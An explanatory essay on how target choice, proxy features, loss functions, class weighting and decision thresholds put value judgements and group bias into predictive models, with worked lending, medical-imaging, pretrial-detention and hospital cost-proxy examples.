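# How Loss Functions, Input Features and Class Imbalance Build Values and Bias into Predictive Models

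## Where do value judgements enter a predictive model?

A predictive model is a formula that turns recorded facts about a person into an estimate of something nobody knows yet. Banks use such models to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate which patients will need extra care, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. In supervised learning, the usual method, the builders gather past cases whose outcomes they know, and a computer searches for the formula whose estimates come closest to those outcomes. Much of the dispute over bias in these models concerns how to measure closeness and which outcomes the models should estimate.

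A lender's staff who want to predict default first choose a target, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. Each borrower's recorded value is a label. The staff also choose the features, which are the model's inputs, and a loss function, the formula that scores each prediction error. During training, the computer looks for the model with the lowest average loss. The trained model gives each applicant a probability of default. The staff then set a threshold on that probability, refuse the applicants above it, and report an overall measure of how well the model works.

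At each of these steps, someone has to make a choice that loan records alone cannot settle. Philosophers disagree about how deeply value judgements enter into learning algorithms. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, argues that some arguments that every learning algorithm is value-laden are too hasty, because considerations of sound inference also motivate and justify how algorithms are designed. But Sterkenburg accepts that putting those considerations into practice inevitably brings in value judgements of other kinds, which is enough to support the point about the lender.

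### What counts as a default

"Default" has no clear definition, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning. Defaults differ in how much of the debt the lender recovers and how long the borrower has to pay, so lenders adopt a rule. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) follows guidelines from the European Banking Authority. Its definition covers any borrower more than 90 days behind on a material debt, as well as bankruptcies, write-offs, and distressed restructurings that cost the lender at least 1% in present value. In the US Federal Reserve data that Barocas and colleagues analyse, a person performs badly if they are 90 days late on any account, or if they acquire a public record or a new account with a collection agency.

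A borrower who never misses a loan payment but lets a phone bill go to collections would probably be labelled good under the European rule and bad under the American rule. More loan data would not help the lender choose between the rules, because they measure different things.

The choice can also move burdens from one group to another. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives an example from hiring. An employer who wants a model to find good employees has to define "good", and might choose "rarely late". If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, that target puts them at a disadvantage, even if they outperform their colleagues in everything else.

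When the records do not contain the quantity people care about, builders sometimes use something that is easier to get. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses bank account ownership as the target in place of an African digital lender's decision about which applicants to underwrite. It warns that differences between groups in account ownership may not carry over to default. Whether someone has an account depends partly on whether there is a branch nearby.

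Labels also go missing in a systematic way. A lender learns whether someone repays only after lending to them. As *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) notes, builders therefore often fit credit models to accepted applicants and then apply them to everyone who asks for a loan. If loan officers used to turn away most applicants from one neighbourhood, the records show whether loans were repaid for only a few of them. The builders have to make an assumption about whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, and they can do little to check it against their records.

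### Features, and two things called "proxy"

A lender can use data to measure how much a feature improves a model's predictions, but whether it ought to hold that feature against applicants is a value judgement. Suppose that applicants from one zip code default slightly more often than others with the same income and payment history. Adding the zip code to the model will probably lower the average loss, but it will also count the neighbours' defaults against a careful borrower who lives there.

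Law partly determines this choice. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex or age, on the basis of which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 lists race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. US lenders leave race and sex out of their features for legal reasons, though other features may still carry the same information.

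People use the word "proxy" for two different things, and confusing them muddles arguments about bias. A proxy target replaces the quantity people care about, as when a model predicts medical cost instead of illness, or lateness on any account instead of default on this loan. A proxy feature stands in for a protected characteristic, as a zip code may for race. Fixing one problem does not fix the other, so a lender that drops every geographical feature may still be predicting the wrong outcome.

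### Loss, training and threshold

The simplest loss function for a yes-or-no prediction assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. Barocas and colleagues show that, under this loss, the best possible rule for a lender predicts default exactly when its probability is above one half. The loss function treats a bad loan and a lost good customer as equally serious mistakes, which few lenders would accept. More generally, Champion (2025) writes in *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* that the decision maker typically chooses preferences among the possible right and wrong results and encodes them in a single performance measure.

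The builders can also train on a loss that scores the probability itself, such as the squared error

$$(y - r)^2,$$

where *y* is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not, and *r* is the predicted probability. The value of *r* that makes the average of this loss smallest is the true share of defaulters among people with the same features. That sounds more neutral, and in a way it is, but the lender still has to turn probabilities into decisions. The question of which mistakes matter more has only moved from the loss function to the threshold.

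Even training, which seems purely mechanical, involves a value judgement, because someone has to decide how much each record counts in the average error that the computer minimises. Giving every record equal weight is a defensible choice, but it means that in a file of 10,000 borrowers, 50 members of a small minority carry only 0.5% of the weight. A model can then be badly wrong about all 50 with very little effect on the average.

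Suppose the lender tests its model on 2,000 past loans with known outcomes, half made to members of group A and half to members of group B. In this made-up example, the model produces only two scores, 5% and 30%, and the lender sets its threshold at 15%.

| Predicted probability and decision | What happened | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5%: approve | Repaid | 760 | 380 | 1,140 |
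| 5%: approve | Defaulted | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 30%: refuse | Repaid | 140 | 420 | 560 |
| 30%: refuse | Defaulted | 60 | 180 | 240 |
| All | | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Default is the "positive" case here because it is what the lender is looking for. A false positive is a person whom the model marks as a defaulter but who repaid; there are 560. A false negative is a person whom the lender would approve but who defaulted; there are 60. Recall is the share of actual positive cases that the model identifies, here 240 of 300 defaulters, or 80%. The base rate is the share of positive cases in a population. It is 15% overall, 10% in group A and 20% in group B. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The model is perfectly calibrated, since 60 of the 1,200 people with a score of 5% defaulted (5%), as did 240 of the 800 with a score of 30% (30%).

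In hiring or admissions, the positive case is usually the good outcome, so a false negative is a good candidate whom the employer or school turns away. In lending, a good customer whom the lender turns away is a false positive. Barocas and colleagues call this switch "a frequent source of terminological confusion", so it helps to check which outcome a study treats as positive before reading its error rates.

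With its threshold at 15%, the lender avoids 240 defaults but loses 560 customers who would have repaid. At any threshold above 30%, it would approve everybody, lose no good customers and bear all 300 defaults. Whether the 15% threshold is worth using depends on how much a default costs the lender compared with a lost customer, and on whether the lender counts the harm a refusal does to the customer.

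### Reporting a score

The model predicts 1,380 of the 2,000 cases correctly, an accuracy of 69%. A lender that assumed everyone would repay would be right 85% of the time but would find none of the defaults, whereas the model finds 80% of them. The model is therefore worse than that assumption by accuracy but better by recall, the share of defaults found.

Accuracy also depends on every earlier step in building the model. It is always measured against a chosen output variable, as Cofone (2025) stresses in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, so a model can predict the wrong target very accurately.

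Credit analysts often prefer the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lending platform. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers built two models from the platform's features, one blind to race and gender and one that used estimates of both based on borrowers' names. The AUCs were 0.665 and 0.667, a difference well within the margin of error. But the blind model clearly underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women, which the AUC did not reveal. The other model's estimates matched the observed default rates in every group.

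### Comparing groups

To see a difference like that, one has to compute some measure separately for each group. Of the several possible measures, three matter most for what follows.

The simplest measure is the gap in approval rates. In the table, the lender approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, so group B's rate is half of group A's. According to Coots and colleagues, dividing one group's rate by another's in this way is the most common way to assess the fairness of algorithmic lending. They also give the main objection, which is that a low approval rate may simply reflect a difference in creditworthiness.

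The gap in recall compares the share of positive cases, here defaulters, that the model finds in each group. It finds 60% in group A (60 of 100) and 90% in group B (180 of 200). Group B's higher recall comes with more refusals of people who repaid, so it does not mean the model serves that group better. The lender refuses 420 of the 800 people in group B who repaid (more than half), against 140 of 900 in group A (about 16%).

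The calibration gap is the difference between the two groups' default rates among people with the same score. Here it is zero. In both group A and group B, exactly 30% of people with a score of 30% defaulted, and exactly 5% of people with a score of 5% did.

Whether the model is fair depends on the standard used. A given score means the same thing in both groups, but applicants in group B who would repay every instalment faced more than three times the risk of refusal faced by similar applicants in group A.

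In this example, adjusting the decisions for group B can equalize either approval rates or recall, but not both. If the lender approves 80% of group B, as it does for group A, it has to approve 400 of group B's 600 high scorers. If it picks them at random, recall in group B drops to 30%, half the figure for group A. If it instead equalizes recall at 60%, it approves 60% of group B, 20 points below group A. Under either policy, it also treats people with identical scores differently according to their group.

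When base rates differ, the three gaps generally cannot all be zero, apart from trivial cases such as approving everyone. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a precise version of this for scores. Three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal: calibration within each group, the same average score for the positive cases of both groups, and the same average score for the negative cases of both groups. Neither exception applies in the table, where people who repaid have an average score of about 9% in group A and about 18% in group B.

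Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, point out that applying a single threshold to perfectly calibrated scores generally produces decisions that mean different things in different groups. With a realistic spread of scores above the threshold, the people the lender refuses in one group would usually default at a different rate from those it refuses in the other. The made-up example avoids this only because it has a single score on each side of the threshold.

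Real credit scores show the same conflict. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Hendren, Bakker and colleagues (2025) linked the credit records of over 25 million Americans to census and tax data. Their two tests for bias give opposite results, so critics and defenders of credit scoring can both cite the study correctly. At any given score, Black borrowers fall behind on payments more often than others, so by the calibration test the scores are too generous to them. Yet among people with the same later repayment behaviour, Black borrowers have lower scores. *Why do some people pay loans on time?*, a Minneapolis Fed article about the research, reports an average gap of more than 30 points among 25-year-olds with spotless records both before and after they were scored.

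Calculation alone leaves most of the lender's questions unanswered. How much worse is a missed default than a lost good customer, and who should decide? What happens when a convenient target no longer tracks the outcome it replaced? If race can still be inferred from the other features after the builders delete it, how would anyone detect that, and would restoring it do more good than harm? And what can a lender do for a group so small that its errors barely affect the average?

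## What does a loss function say about which errors matter?

The lender in the made-up example refused everyone with a predicted probability of default above 15%. Whether that was sensible depends on what its mistakes cost, and simple algebra relates those costs to the threshold.

Suppose a decision-maker "acts" by treating someone as a positive case: refusing the loan, starting antibiotics, keeping a defendant in jail. Write $c_{FP}$ for the cost of a false positive and $c_{FN}$ for the cost of a false negative, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If a person has probability *p* of being a positive case, acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. Holding back has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Acting is cheaper when $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ is less than $p\,c_{FN}$, which rearranges to

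$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) credits the computer scientist Charles Elkan with deriving this threshold for machine learning in 2001. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

| Cost of a false negative relative to a false positive | Act when *p* is above | Most false positives worth accepting to find one true case |
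|---|---:|---:|
| 1:1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4:1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 99:1 | 0.01 | 99 |

The rule also works backwards. Anyone who uses a threshold *t* is acting as if a false negative is (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false positive, so the lender's 15% threshold implies that a default costs about 5.7 times as much as a lost good customer. But the made-up model produces only two scores, 5% and 30%, so the lender's decisions fit a wide range of cost ratios. Refusing the high scorers loses 560 good customers and avoids 240 defaults, which is worthwhile if the ratio is above about 2.3. Approving the low scorers gains 1,140 good customers and lets in 60 defaults, which is worthwhile if the ratio is below 19.

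Many software packages turn probabilities into yes-or-no answers at 0.5 unless the user changes the setting. An analyst who keeps that default treats the two kinds of error as equally serious, whether or not anyone at the bank or hospital agrees. Accuracy also counts the two errors equally, which is why the lender's model looked worse than no model by that measure.

The formula requires calibrated probabilities. A threshold of 1% is wrong if people with a score of 1% actually fall ill 5% of the time. If correct decisions also have costs, such as the price of a treatment the patient needed, then $c_{FP}$ and $c_{FN}$ must each be the extra cost of the wrong decision over the right one.

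### One number for a hundred patients

When a model predicts an amount, the form of the loss function also affects people, even if nobody has weighted any particular error. Suppose a clinic has 100 patients, of whom 90 need no nurse visits and 10 need one a week. Their records are identical, so the model has to predict the same number of weekly visits, *r*, for all of them.

If the builders minimise squared error, the total loss is

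$$90r^2 + 10(1-r)^2,$$

and setting its derivative, 180*r* − 20(1 − *r*), to zero gives *r* = 0.1. If they minimise absolute error, the total is 90*r* + 10(1 − *r*), or 10 + 80*r*, which is smallest at *r* = 0. They could also look at the two groups separately and minimise the squared error of whichever group is worse off. That error is the larger of *r*² and (1 − *r*)², and it is smallest where the two are equal, at *r* = 0.5.

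| What the builders minimise | Visits per week | Squared error for each of the 90 | Squared error for each of the 10 | Average over all 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Absolute error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Squared error | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Squared error of the worse-off group | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The patients and their needs are the same in every row. Minimising absolute error gives the median need, so the ten patients get nothing, and they would still get nothing if there were 49 of them. Minimising squared error gives the mean, so their influence grows with their number. Under the rule in the last row, their number has no influence, and a single patient who needed a weekly visit would raise the prediction to 0.5 visits a week for the other 99. This is a serious objection to that rule, and it also applies to training methods aimed at the worst-off group. The clinic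 would also make 45 unnecessary visits a week and still leave ten people with half of what they need.

People who care only about total harm could defend either of the first two rows. They would disagree about whether one large unmet need is worse than ten equal small errors that add up to the same amount. Under squared error it is ten times worse, and under absolute error it is equally bad. *Normative Principles for Evaluating Fairness in Machine Learning* (Leben, 2020) uses rival moral principles for distribution problems, based on intentions, compensation, desert, consent or consequences, to explain why people favour different fairness measures.

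The clinic could also keep absolute error but count unmet need *k* times as heavily as unnecessary visits. The total becomes 90*r* + 10*k*(1 − *r*), and the best answer switches from 0 to 1 once *k* exceeds 9. This follows the threshold rule, because each patient has a 10% chance of needing the visit, and 10% is the threshold when a false negative counts nine times as much as a false positive.

### Can the modeller leave the costs to someone else?

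The philosopher of science Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. In his view, how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, he thought we should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

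In 2000, Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research, before anyone has a hypothesis to accept. One of Douglas's cases was the study of the toxic pollutant dioxin in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same liver slides disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Calling the doubtful slides malignant makes needless regulation more likely, while calling them benign makes harm to the public more likely.

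The Prindle Institute (2021), an ethics centre, describes how the philosopher Koray Karaca applies the idea to machine learning. The choices made in building a model often rest on simplified background assumptions, and different assumptions lead to models that can make different errors. If a finite set of records is not enough to determine which model to use, someone has to judge which errors would be worse.

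Richard Jeffrey gave the standard reply to Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and let whoever acts on it judge how bad each error would be. I think this argument is more persuasive for predictive models than it was for laboratory science, because the model already outputs a probability. A hospital and an insurer can apply different thresholds to the same estimate, and a programmer whom no patient chose does not get to decide how bad it is to miss a case of pneumonia.

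Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists could report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 8% has to accept that 8% is the right figure, and so has to decide whether the evidence for that figure is good enough. Jeffrey denied that holding a degree of belief means accepting a hypothesis about it. I doubt this exchange matters much to a hospital, which can ask for a margin of error along with the figure.

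Douglas's point is harder to avoid, because caution can enter a model through its training labels. A pneumonia model estimates the probability that an image carries the label "pneumonia". If the people who labelled the training images tended to call doubtful shadows pneumonia, the probabilities already reflect their caution. A hospital that then lowers its threshold to be cautious will add to that caution without being able to tell from the model's output.

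Even a modeller who only wants good probabilities has to choose a loss function. Squared error and logarithmic loss are both *proper*, which means that the true probability gives the lowest expected loss, so a perfect model would give the same answers under either. Real models make errors, and the two losses penalise them differently depending on where they occur. As Autor and colleagues note, Buja, Stuetzle and Shen showed in 2005 that a proper loss can be written as a weighted sum of the errors made at every possible threshold. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, while logarithmic loss gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. A modeller who knows that doctors will act at a probability of 1% therefore has reason to care which loss is used.

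So a modeller who reports probabilities still makes some value judgements, but this does not mean that the loss function should include the harm of a missed pneumonia. Whether including it leads to better decisions is an empirical question.

### Weights before training or after

The usual way to put costs into training is class weighting, which means multiplying the loss on one class so that errors on it count for more. Suppose the builders use the logarithmic loss and multiply it by *w* for positive cases. For people whose true probability is *p*, a model that outputs *q* has an expected loss of

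$$-\,w\,p\log q \;-\; (1-p)\log(1-q).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives the output with the lowest loss:

$$q = \frac{wp}{wp + 1 - p}.$$

The weight effectively multiplies the odds by *w*. With a weight of 99, a true probability of 1% becomes an output of 50%, 10% becomes about 92%, and 50% becomes 99%. Applying the default threshold of 0.5 to these outputs is the same as applying a threshold of 1% to the true probabilities, which is the right threshold for a cost ratio of 99:1.

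The price is that the outputs are no longer probabilities. A doctor who sees "90%" from such a model may not realise that the patient has only about an 8% chance of pneumonia. To get the probability back, one divides the odds by *w* again:

$$p = \frac{q}{q + w(1-q)}.$$

This works only to the extent that the trained model reached the lowest-loss output, so the builders should check the recovered probabilities against real patients' outcomes. It is also easy to count the costs twice. If one team trains with a weight of 99 and another sets the threshold at 1% to account for the same costs, the hospital will treat anyone with a true probability above roughly 1 in 10,000.

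Builders often choose weights for reasons unrelated to costs. When one class is rare, they may weight it by its rarity so that both classes contribute equally to the loss. In the lender's file, where 15% of borrowers default, that gives a weight of 85/15, or about 5.7, and a threshold of 0.5 on the outputs then corresponds to 15% on the true probabilities. This sets a cost ratio even if nobody considered costs. *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022) reports that an influential X-ray model used a weight of about 0.99 on pneumonia (and so about 0.01 on its absence) because only 1.27% of the images showed the disease. It adds that the greater harm of a missed case also appears to have influenced the choice of loss function. A reader cannot tell from the weight alone how much of it reflects a judgement about harm.

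Autor and colleagues tested whether such weights help even when models are judged by the costs the weights represent. They compared training a model with the weights in the loss function to training the same kind of model without weights and then applying the formula for *q* to its predictions. If people are right to put their costs into training, the first method should do better on this measure.

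The X-ray experiment used 91,324 chest images, each labelled with a single disease or with no finding. The researchers trained a deep neural network to classify them, and in separate experiments gave a weight of 99 to one of four conditions. They also ran two experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard collections of small photographs of everyday objects. These used a different type of network and put the weight on the hardest class in each collection, which was cats in CIFAR-10 and maple trees in CIFAR-100. The researchers trained every model five times to help distinguish real differences from chance variation.

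The table gives average results on images not used in training. The weighted loss measures the quality of the probabilities, and lower is better. The decision score counts a correct identification of the weighted class 99 times as much as any other correct answer, and higher is better.

| Class with a weight of 99 | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights afterwards | Decision score, weights in training | Decision score, weights afterwards |
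|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration (a shadow in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights afterwards gave a lower weighted loss in every row, by 7% for pneumonia and 27% for cats. Its worst run beat the best run of weighted training in every row except infiltration. When the researchers instead weighted every disease by its rarity, applying the weights afterwards again gave a lower loss, by about 4%. Without that adjustment, however, predictions from unweighted training did worse than weighted training on pneumonia.

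Decisions improved much less. The decision score rose by about 6% for pneumonia and 2% for pneumothorax, by less than 1% for the photographs, and not at all for the other two conditions. A better probability changes a decision only if it crosses the threshold, so smaller gains are expected. But a hospital manager should look at the last two columns of the table first.

### Learning and choosing

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two parts of training, one in which the model *learns* to tell cases apart and one in which it *chooses* what to output given what it has learned. They use the economic language of incentives, but the mechanism is calculus. Training changes the model in whatever direction lowers the loss, so a distinction that barely lowers the loss has little effect on the model.

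A weight of 99 on errors for pneumonia patients leads to the right decisions, since it pushes the outputs to where a cautious doctor would want them, but it also squeezes most of them together near 100%. Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia, and a pattern in their X-rays would split the group into one half with a 10% risk and another with a 90% risk. Finding that pattern would cut the unweighted logarithmic loss for the group by 53%. It would cut the weighted loss by only 31%, because the outputs would move only from 99% to 92% for one half and 99.9% for the other. If only errors on pneumonia patients counted, the best output would be 100% for everyone, and no pattern could reduce the loss further.

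I find the result more convincing than the explanation. The paper acknowledges that a heavy weight can strengthen the incentive to learn when probabilities are very close to 0 or 1. Pneumonia appears in only 0.3% of the training images, so a large share of the true probabilities may well be that extreme.

Noise is another possible cause. By my calculation, about 200 pneumonia images carried nearly a quarter of the total weight in training, so a few odd or mislabelled ones could have done a lot of damage. Autor and colleagues consider a related explanation from regression theory, that unweighted estimates are more precise. They object that unweighted predictions should then outperform weighted ones without any adjustment, which doesn't happen. But unadjusted predictions would do badly on a weighted score however precise they were, because they estimate a different quantity.

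Both applications involve neural networks that classify images into many categories, with one class weighted 99:1. Most lenders and courts deal with only two outcomes, and the evidence for that case is weaker. In an earlier study, Caplin and colleagues trained models to detect only whether pneumonia was present, and found that too heavy a weight made the predictions less informative. Autor and colleagues describe the effects in that study as statistically significant but economically small. They also cite a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues, which concluded that including costs in the decision matters more than the stage at which they are included.

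Weighted training also has theoretical support. In *Binary choice with asymmetric loss in a data-rich environment*, Babii, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that when each record is weighted according to the costs, several standard training methods lead to the same decisions as the threshold rule, provided that the model is flexible enough and the training works well. Weights may even help a simple model that cannot get all the probabilities right, by making it more accurate near the threshold, where accuracy affects decisions.

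For most two-outcome problems I would still train without weights, check calibration and then account for how serious each type of error is. I would do this even without a 7% gain, because the outputs remain probabilities that a doctor can read and the hospital can revise its judgments about the errors without retraining the model.

### When the costs differ from person to person

The loss functions discussed so far weight all false positives equally and all false negatives equally. This is hard to defend in pretrial detention, where a judge decides whether to hold a defendant before trial. Wrongly holding someone for two months does more harm than wrongly holding them for a week, and releasing someone who then commits an assault does more harm than releasing someone who then shoplifts.

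Babii and colleagues allow for this by making the threshold a function of the person's characteristics, *c*(*x*). It equals the cost of a false positive for that person divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative. The judge detains a defendant whose probability of reoffending exceeds *c*(*x*).

Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of reoffending and, purely for illustration, a day of wrongful detention counts as a loss of 1 unit and the feared crime as a loss of 40. A defendant who would spend 10 days in jail has a threshold of 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, so the judge should detain them. One who would spend 60 days has a threshold of 60/(60 + 40), or 60%, and should go free. If the second defendant's feared crime were a violent one with a loss of 540 units, the threshold would drop to 10% and the judge should detain them too. A single cut-off on the risk score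 would treat all three cases alike.

The researchers applied their method to 8,227 defendants in Broward County, Florida, half of them African American. Of these defendants, 33% had a recorded reoffence within two years of release. The news organisation ProPublica had compiled the data to examine COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and found that its false positive rate was about twice as high for African American defendants as for others.

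In this application, the weight given to an error depends on the defendant's race. The researchers give false positives more weight for African American defendants, which raises the risk threshold for jailing them, until their false positive rate matches that of other defendants. If a false negative counts four times as much as a false positive, the ordinary threshold is a 20% risk of reoffending. Doubling the weight of a false positive for one group raises that group's threshold to 33%. Fewer African American defendants who would not have reoffended then stay in jail, but the judge also releases more who will reoffend, and a defendant with a 25% risk is released if African American and jailed otherwise.

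Babii and colleagues argue that this is transparent, because anyone can read the policy choice from the weights. I agree that an explicit weight is better than a default nobody noticed. But weights by race have a different basis from the weights by days in jail in the invented example. People can use evidence to argue about how much harm a day in jail does. The researchers picked the racial weight because it makes two error rates equal, so it is not an estimate of how much more a wrongful detention harms an African American defendant. To defend it, a court would have to explain why equal false positive rates should take priority over the other measures of fairness.

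## What goes wrong when a model predicts a convenient substitute?

Weights and thresholds only help if the model predicts what the decision-maker cares about. Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra nursing to its sickest patients, but its model predicts next year's medical bills because bills are already on file. Suppose also that each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of treatment a year in group A but only $1,500 in group B, whose members live further from a clinic. A model that predicted every bill to the dollar would give the same score, $6,000, to a patient in group A with three illnesses and a patient in group B with four.

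This model predicts every bill exactly, so no loss function can improve it, and it is perfectly calibrated in both groups. Yet whatever threshold the hospital sets, patients in group B need a third more illnesses than patients in the other group to reach it. The bill is a stand-in (or proxy) target for illness.

### Medical costs in place of illness

A very similar case occurred in American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial tool that picked patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The researchers did not name the maker, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified it as Optum. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year.

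The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs, costs, age and sex but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward anyone whose score was above the 97th percentile and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The researchers had records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients, and could compare the scores with later costs and health.

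The tool looked fair when judged by cost, because Black and White patients with similar scores went on to cost similar amounts: $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score, and $35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5% of scores. It looked much less fair when judged by illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney function than White patients with the same score.

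The two findings fit together because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include transport, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients, but the study could not measure how much each contributed. Average bills would not have revealed the problem because they were 12% higher for Black patients, who had 58% more chronic conditions than White patients.

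The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation rather than a model. The researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The swaps relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, information that no model has in advance, and were made in only one direction. So 46.5% measures the size of the gap but is a poor guide to what a better model would achieve.

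In a separate experiment, the researchers tested better models. They trained three on two-thirds of their data, without race as an input, and changed only the target between them. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% of risk in the remaining third.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
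|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The model trained on chronic conditions was clearly worse at finding expensive patients, but it found almost as much of the avoidable cost as the model trained on total costs. These programmes mostly prevent emergencies, so total cost was a weak target even for a manager who cared only about money.

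Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if they had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each score band.

None of the three targets measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Hospitals assume that the sickest patients benefit most, which is plausible but is another substitution, this time of sickness for benefit. A patient with six conditions that nurses can't help with might benefit less than a patient with two that they can.

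### Attempts to catch the problem earlier

After seeing the results, the maker repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million commercially insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The maker and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The trial used the maker's own data, and in 2019 putting an improved target into the product was still a goal.

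Other companies took notice, and in 2020 the actuarial firm Milliman tested its own risk scores for the same kind of bias. But routine checking developed slowly. According to *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024), health researchers still had no agreed quantitative method for checking whether models in use were biased.

*RISED* (2026) proposes that a hospital check a model before using it by comparing the model's ranking of patients with a separate measure of clinical need. That measure must not depend on the training labels or the features behind them, it must come from outside the model's data pipeline, and a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use. Medical cost would fail all three requirements for a tool like the one above. The check is only diagnostic, so a bad result does not stop a hospital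 from using the model. If two measures of need give different results, the hospital is supposed to look for a better measure.

Another way to check a model is to test whether it predicts something it should not. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) trained a model to predict law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The test rescales the model's scores to predict each of several outcomes and compares the losses. The model passed for gender, which it predicted less well than it predicted academic success, but failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students.

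The result for race is less damning than it sounds, because the test could fail a model that contained no information about race. White students made up 93% of the data, so a model that gave every student a 93% chance of being White would have an average squared error of about 0.07. A model that gave every student a 50% chance of beating the median grade would have an error of 0.25. The AUC does not have this problem, and it is still worrying. It was 0.89 for race but only 0.63 for the first-year grades that the model was supposed to predict.

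### A wrong target or wrong labels

A stand-in target is easy to confuse with label bias, which is systematic error in the recorded labels of one group. Coston recounts that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find welfare fraud but used a stand-in target, whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. The records of inaccuracies may have been flawless, but some inaccuracies are honest mistakes rather than fraud. Label bias can occur even when a model predicts exactly what its users want to know, such as whether someone has diabetes. If one group gets poor medical care, its members' diabetes more often goes undiagnosed, and the records list sick people as healthy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives underdiagnosis as a typical source of label bias.

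Many researchers use "label bias" for both problems, including the hospital tool's, but the distinction is worth keeping because the remedies differ. The department could choose another target. The builders of the diabetes model already have the right target but need better records, or at least a good estimate of who is missing from them.

A model can have both problems, and fixing one may expose the other. A count of chronic conditions is a better target than cost, but it includes only conditions that doctors have diagnosed. If Black patients see doctors less often, the count will miss more of their illnesses, and the gap in the 2019 study was probably larger than measured. The study's laboratory results help, but they exist only for people who got tested.

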